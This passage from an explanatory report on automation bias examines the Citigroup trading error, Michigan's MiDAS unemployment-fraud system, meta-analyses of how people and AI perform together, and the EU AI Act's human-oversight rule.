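| The trading system refused another part | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares, partly because an algorithm had split the orders into pieces to sell over the rest of the day. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting a positive exposure of just over $1 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

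The default-interventionist model fits much of this. The number in the first field looked right, so nothing prompted the trader to deliberate, but when the risk screen showed a plainly wrong figure, the trader investigated at once. It is less clear why the $196 billion total in the final box did not prompt the trader to investigate too. The trader may have treated the box as a formality after dismissing the previous one, or looked at the figure without taking it in. The rational-effort account explains why someone would not scroll through 40 screens of warnings, but it fits the final box less well, because reading one total takes almost no effort.

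### Limits that the trader could not override

The staff who monitored trading did not catch the error either. Within seconds of the orders' arrival, the trading system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally handled these alerts was away on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and checked newswires to find out why. A separate risk team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

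An earlier incident at the same firm shows how acting on an alert can also cause an error. In May 2018, Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part. They did not notice the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed up the share price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Staff had handled alerts in sequence because the monitoring system did not rank them by size or link related orders.

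In 2022 Citigroup's hard blocks worked as designed, but the bank had set them too high. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per stock, while the main hard block stopped only orders above $2 billion. The London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and its $4 billion limit would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup gave the London desk the same limit 11 days after the incident.

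The trading system had another control that suspended orders for a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the trigger from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight of the orders. People therefore still need to review automatic limits from time to time, though they can do so without a deadline.

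The error formula's two rates also apply to a limit, which can catch wrong orders and stop right ones. A basket limit of $4 billion was about 70 times the intended sale, so it would seldom stop an ordinary order, yet the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. The soft block on the basket's total started at $100 million, less than twice the intended sale, so it probably appeared for many legitimate orders, which would give traders a reason to dismiss it. Limits can replace a reviewer only for errors large enough to stand out. If the trader had typed $85 million instead of $58 million, a $4 billion limit would have let the order through.

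### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Trading systems leave people little time to intervene. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had no such time pressure, but from October 2013 to August 2015 it let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a computer system, decide whether some people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between people's claims and employers' records.

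The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a person's quarterly pay over every week of the quarter. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight, the formula would assign her $500 for each of the 13 weeks. She would then appear to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits.

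When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and applied fixed rules called logic trees to the response. Failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did choosing certain multiple-choice answers, according to a federal appeals court's 2023 opinion (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. After that, the state could demand repayment and penalties, refuse new benefits, take tax refunds or deduct money from wages.

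MiDAS may also have often issued accusations without all the information it needed because of a major fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press that point to this fault.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. In August 2015 the agency's director switched off the automatic findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system could not make such findings, which required a full investigation and a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations.

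### Findings reversed with and without an investigator

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from a 2016 review of 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the reviewed cases were not fraudulent. The Associated Press (2017) gives 93 per cent as the rate for cases MiDAS had decided automatically. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, but press reports describe it as the agency's own.

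Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the Auditor General, the fraud finding was affirmed in only 8 per cent of appeals, and calls this a 92 per cent error rate. But people are more likely to appeal a finding they believe is wrong, so appeals cannot give the error rate for all findings.

In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency describes its later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The review separates findings made by computer alone from those that also involved an investigator.

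| Sample | Number of findings | Share reversed or not affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Completed review, computer alone, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Completed review, investigator involved, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Findings that claimants appealed | Not reported | 92% |

If the completed review included all the first review's cases and left those results unchanged, it reversed about 74 per cent of the remaining computer-only findings. The first review's cases were evidently not typical, so the 93 per cent figure probably overstates the rate for all computer-only findings.

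The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that investigators helped, but does not show by how much. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may have received stronger cases. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, so some of the difference may come from what claimants told the agency.

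The samples also contain only people whom the agency found to have committed fraud, so the review leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose MiDAS sent investigators 1,000 cases, of which 850 were not fraud, the same share as among the computer-only findings. If investigators upheld all 150 real frauds and 44 per cent of their fraud findings were wrong, they wrongly upheld about 118 cases and cleared the other 732, or 86 per cent of the cases that were not fraud. But if only 44 per cent of the cases they received were not fraud, they could have cleared nobody and still had the same 44 per cent error rate.

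In most reversals, the agency was right that people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but wrong that they had intended fraud. Some reversals also reflect a lack of proof. After the Department of Labor disallowed wage averaging, the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many did not.

### Causes that call for different remedies

Adding a human reviewer does little to correct a bad decision rule if she applies the same rule. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals among 14,454 cases with staff involvement. Averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals, or about a third of all the cases reviewed. An investigator could have caught these errors by asking for weekly pay, but would have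 repeated them if she accepted the agency's method, however carefully she thought.

Missing limits were a separate problem. At Knight and Citigroup, a simple numerical limit could have stopped most or all of the bad orders, even if no one understood the fault. In Michigan, a limit on the number of fraud findings might have alerted managers to a problem, but it could not have identified which claimants were innocent.

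Staff at both trading firms also ignored warnings. Dual-process theories explain the most here, because staff received information that contradicted the machine or their own order and did not stop to consider it. Sending the same warnings to more people might achieve little. Knight needed someone whose job was to act on the emails, and Citigroup needed fewer warnings, with the most serious first.

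In Michigan, some people also lost an effective chance to respond. A claimant knows which weeks she worked, but the file may not include them. Similarly, suppliers sometimes knew things about their customers that were missing from a credit model. Among the reversals with staff involvement, 15 per cent followed new information from the claimant and 7.5 per cent relied on information that had arrived after the decision. An official who read only the original file would not have seen either kind of information.

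The courts disagreed about how much of a chance claimants had to contest the fraud findings. The district court found that the questionnaires did not adequately tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud. In 2019 the appeals court allowed the case to proceed on allegations that most claimants learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had passed. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that each had received questionnaires and notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before the state took any money. The appeals court ruled for the agency's two supervisors because no clearly established law covered that situation. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. Appeals could also be slow. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

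### Why these failures cannot give a general error rate

These three cases are well documented because they went badly. Orders that a limit blocks, or that a trader corrects before clicking "OK", rarely lead to a public investigation. SMARS normally handled about 1 per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares. Calculating its failure rate would require counting the uneventful days as well as the morning of 1 August 2012.

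Michigan's review is more informative because it covered tens of thousands of findings, enough to give a reversal rate for MiDAS. That rate cannot be generalised to other automated benefit decisions, because MiDAS was reviewed for performing so badly. The figures also do not show how often Michigan's staff wrongly accused people before MiDAS. In the 12 months to September 2016, after the automatic findings had ended, administrative judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard. This rate cannot fill that gap, because the cases were not all about fraud and people tend to appeal decisions they think are wrong.

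## What reviews of many studies say about task, workload and expertise

Reviews that combine many experiments give a better idea of how often people miss a machine's errors, though they inherit the weaknesses of those experiments. Well-documented failures cannot show this general rate, and neither can one experiment with a few dozen doctors or pilots. Reviews of automation bias mostly cover how wrong advice affects people. A large meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments statistically, instead compares how people and machines perform together and apart, so it bears more directly on removing a reviewer.

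### Wrong advice compared with no advice

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews research from several fields, focusing on healthcare. In most of it, people performed better overall with a decision aid, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors the aid introduced. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) describes the review more fully. The search returned 13,821 results, from which Goddard kept 74 studies, including 26 from aviation and about 30 from healthcare.

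She pooled only four of them, because few had similar designs and a control group without advice. Three tested how people read electrocardiograms with and without a computer's wrong interpretation. The fourth tested whether nurses noticed errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for drug infusions. With the computer, 54 per cent of decisions were wrong (231 of 427), compared with 42 per cent without it (172 of 407). Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by an estimated 26 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44 per cent).

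The advice therefore accounts for only about 12 of the 54 points. Many researchers do not make this subtraction. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants in total, and found that the most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations.

Even the 26 per cent may be too high. Goddard describes the four studies as ones that found lower accuracy under wrong advice, so she may have left out similar studies that found no effect. Four studies are also too few to show whether journals favoured positive results.

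Goddard also reports four studies that recorded doctors' answers before and after they consulted a computer. Doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of all cases. In one study, by Westbrook and others, the share of right answers rose from 29 to 50 per cent, and four answers went from wrong to right for every one that went from right to wrong. None of the four studies had a control group that answered twice without the computer. In the study with the 11 per cent rate, doctors chose their own electronic sources, so looking something up can mislead people even when no machine recommends an answer.

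### When the combination does worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

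The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of the spread between participants:

g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / pooled standard deviation

J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. If people working with an AI score 70 on average, the AI alone scores 73, and the standard deviation is 13 points, then g is about −0.23. The same g could mean a larger or smaller difference in errors if the scores were more or less spread out.

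Vaccaro and colleagues used two baselines: people alone, and whichever of people or AI had done better alone in that experiment.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
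| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Where the AI alone outperformed people alone, the figure of −0.54 compares the AI followed by a human decision with the AI alone. On average, removing the person would have improved performance in those experiments, although the combination still beat people alone by 0.74. A hospital or bank could therefore truthfully report that software had improved its staff's decisions while getting worse decisions than the software would have made alone. Where people alone outperformed the AI alone, removing them would have considerably reduced performance, because the combination did even better than the people.

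Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They describe an experiment that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. On birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

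The error formula shows how much these reviewers differed. The AI's error rate was 27 per cent on both tasks. On birds, people reduced it to 10 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On hotel reviews, the error rate rose to 31 per cent, so people must have changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. An organisation could not have decided whether to keep the reviewers from the AI's accuracy alone.

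The gain in creative work is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though the difference between it and the loss in decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that writing or drawing lets the person and the AI each do the part they do better, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then picks an answer. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average result (0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87) is too uncertain to show whether that works better.

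The results varied widely between studies. In the comparison with the better of people or AI alone, about 98 per cent of the variation came from something other than sampling error, and the factors in the table explain only some of it. That comparison also slightly favours the baseline, because when people and AI have similar averages, chance helps determine which comes out higher. The comparison with people alone has the opposite problem, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people.

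Newer systems do not seem to have reversed the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant the loss was disappearing. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same group, puts people working with AI 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone. The intervals around the old and new losses overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown either. The 0.53 figure comes from 1,955 effect sizes and the 0.35 figure from only 171, so fewer than one in ten of the results could show whether the person added anything to the machine.

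### Reliability, workload and time

People tend to check a machine less when it seldom fails. Goddard found several studies in which a highly but not perfectly reliable aid made people complacent, while a less reliable one kept them alert. The benefit of review can therefore shrink faster than the machine's error rate. Suppose engineers cut a machine's error rate from 10 to 2 per cent, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent as a result. She then corrects 6 errors in every 1,000 cases instead of 60.

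However, people respond to perceived reliability, which may differ from actual reliability. The Army aviators, for example, used a less accurate aid about as much as a more accurate one. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and others in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A reviewer's early experience with a system may therefore affect how she treats it later.

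The evidence on how workload affects automation bias is mixed. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found the bias even among people with only one task, and concluded in *Automation bias and verification complexity* that the mental load of the decision matters more than the number of tasks. But few of the studies they reviewed had tested the bias statistically against a control condition. In Lyell's own prescribing experiment, the students who missed dangerous medicines reported less mental load than those who caught them. Goddard cites a 2007 study by Xu in which people performed better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely.

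These findings would be consistent if the effect of load depended on its source. A difficult case can focus a reviewer's attention on the evidence, while a ringing phone or a second task distracts from it. The reviews include no direct comparison of these two kinds of load. An organisation that wants careful review has more reason to remove interruptions than to give reviewers only easy cases.

The best evidence on time pressure concerns when people have time to think. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which Cao and others separately varied how long 40 people could look at a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. A short decision time increased the suggestion's influence, while a longer first look encouraged people to trust their own judgement. People resisted the suggestions on spatial puzzles even when hurried. Similarly, the pathology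 specialists reversed correct answers equally often with and without a time limit.

Letting people judge a case before they see the machine's answer might then help. In an experiment by Agudo and others, people who saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But Cabitza and others found that doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, although wrong answers misled them more. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck with their own mistakes. The better order therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong, which is consistent with the error formula.

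### The effort of checking, and what explanations add

Evidence fairly consistently supports the idea that people miss errors partly because checking takes effort. Lyell and Coiera associate automation bias with outputs that are complicated to check, and Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found that people who checked an AI's recommendations about job applicants more thoroughly made better decisions. Participants chose how much to check, though, so those who checked more may also have been more capable or more conscientious. People may also fail to check even when it is easy. The medical students rarely used the drug reference to look up a danger that the software had missed.

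Explaining why a machine reached its answer has mostly helped people less than hoped. Across their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence reliably changed how well people and AI performed together. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Heatmaps seemed to help in the Milan experiment, but it used planted errors, which they may expose more easily than genuine ones.

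Making explanations shorter or longer doesn't solve the problem either. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations misled participants most when the AI was wrong, while in a study of personnel selection, complex ones overloaded them. A study by Vasconcelos and others, in which 731 people solved mazes, suggests that the effort of checking is a more useful distinction than length. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking worth the effort, as the rational-effort account predicts. Checking a proposed route through a maze is faster than finding one. Few explanations of a diagnosis or a credit score are as easy to check, and those that aren't may only give the reader another reason to believe the answer.

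### Holding the reviewer responsible

Telling people they are responsible has mixed effects. Goddard found two studies in which it made people more vigilant and one in which it did not. *Check the box!* cites earlier flight simulations in which making people responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions could reduce automation bias. In Kupfer's own experiment, however, emphasising responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly people checked. Romeo and Conti report that Lyell and Coiera also judged accountability ineffective by itself.

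One possible explanation is that people prioritise whatever their employer measures, so reviewers have a reason to check decisions if they are held responsible for accuracy, but a reason not to if they are judged mainly on clearing a queue. Holding reviewers responsible also doesn't give them evidence or knowledge they lack, so it should help least where checking is hard.

### Expertise in the task and experience with the machine

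In these reviews, knowing the task protects people from wrong computer advice more reliably than anything else. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those with better diagnostic skills or special training in wound care agreed less often with wrong AI recommendations. When a computer gave a single wrong reading of an electrocardiogram, doctors specialising in cardiology were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for other doctors, so even the specialists were still wrong more than half the time.

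*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found less automation bias where experts did tasks suited to their field. It suggests this is because experts can often decide from the raw data, for example by choosing a treatment from a patient's records, and so have their own answer to compare with the machine's. However, the studies it covered also differed in how realistic the tasks were and how much participants cared about them, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

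Having one's own answer can cause errors too. Romeo and Conti include three studies that found no general automation bias. Participants, including 124 police officers in one study, were more likely to accept recommendations that matched what they already thought. Reviewers like these would catch some wrong outputs but reject correct ones that surprised them. They could also make decisions less fair. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people were more inclined to act on a low score and end a teacher's contract when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it sounded Dutch.

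Experience with a particular machine is different from expertise in the task and can work against it. Goddard cites a 2005 study by Bailey in which people monitored a system less well as they became familiar with it. They had learned how it usually behaved, which helps in operating a machine but makes rare failures easier to miss. In the space-capsule experiments, by contrast, participants checked more after they had seen the aid fail. If seeing failures explains the difference, an afternoon of practice on known errors may teach a reviewer more than years of smooth operation.

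People who know more about AI in general do not always make better use of its advice. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 people, who classified aircraft with an AI's advice. Those who knew least about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately. A short course could in principle move people from the first group to the second and make them worse reviewers. However, the survey compared different people and did not test what happens when someone learns more.

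### What laboratory experiments distort

Experimenters need many wrong outputs to measure how people respond to them, as in the chatbot and mammogram experiments. These frequent errors make the total harm from wrong advice look larger than it would be with a good machine. But they also give participants more chances to become suspicious, so reviewers at work, who see errors rarely, may miss a larger share of them than participants do. Goddard observed that the studies in her review rarely stated how reliable the aid was.

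Low stakes probably make people check too little. A doctor risks harming a patient and a trader risks losing a job, and these risks should motivate checking more than the small payments in Shaw and Nave's experiment did. But experiments usually last an hour or less, and participants know someone is studying their decisions. Experiments also do not reproduce the thousandth similar case, a growing backlog or a manager who complains about delays.

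Many participants are online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Given the evidence on expertise, this is a serious reason not to apply their miss rates to professionals. It does not easily explain the finding that adding a person to a good machine worsens the results, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of participant in how well the person and machine together performed compared with the better of the two alone. Experts may reject more of the machine's advice, both bad and good.

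Researchers also choose the tasks, mostly cases with a known right answer that a person and a machine can each attempt alone. Much real review is different. A benefits official may have to phone a claimant before anyone can know the right answer, and an experiment that supplies a complete file leaves out that part of the job. An average over such tasks also counts a rare disaster as one error among many, although preventing it may be the main reason for having a reviewer.

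### The EU rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that assess a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

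These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Awareness has some value. In Kupfer's experiment, people who learned that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly. But a similar warning did not stop the medical students from following most false alerts, and training helped Skitka's students with wrong recommendations but not with missed events. An official who has heard about automation bias may therefore check a doubtful accusation of fraud more carefully, yet still overlook an underpaid claimant whom the software does not flag.

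Romeo and Conti, citing a legal analysis by Ruschemeier and Hondrich, state that the Act does not adequately address automation bias in decisions that people and machines share. The other duties in Article 14 should help somewhat, because an output is easier to check when the overseer can interpret it and knows the system's limits. But the article sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch or how many correct outputs they wrongly change. A company could measure both by mixing cases with known answers into ordinary work, including some that the machine had wrongly passed over.

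The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks should catch more errors than a shared one, but both people start from the system's proposed match, so they may still make the same mistake.
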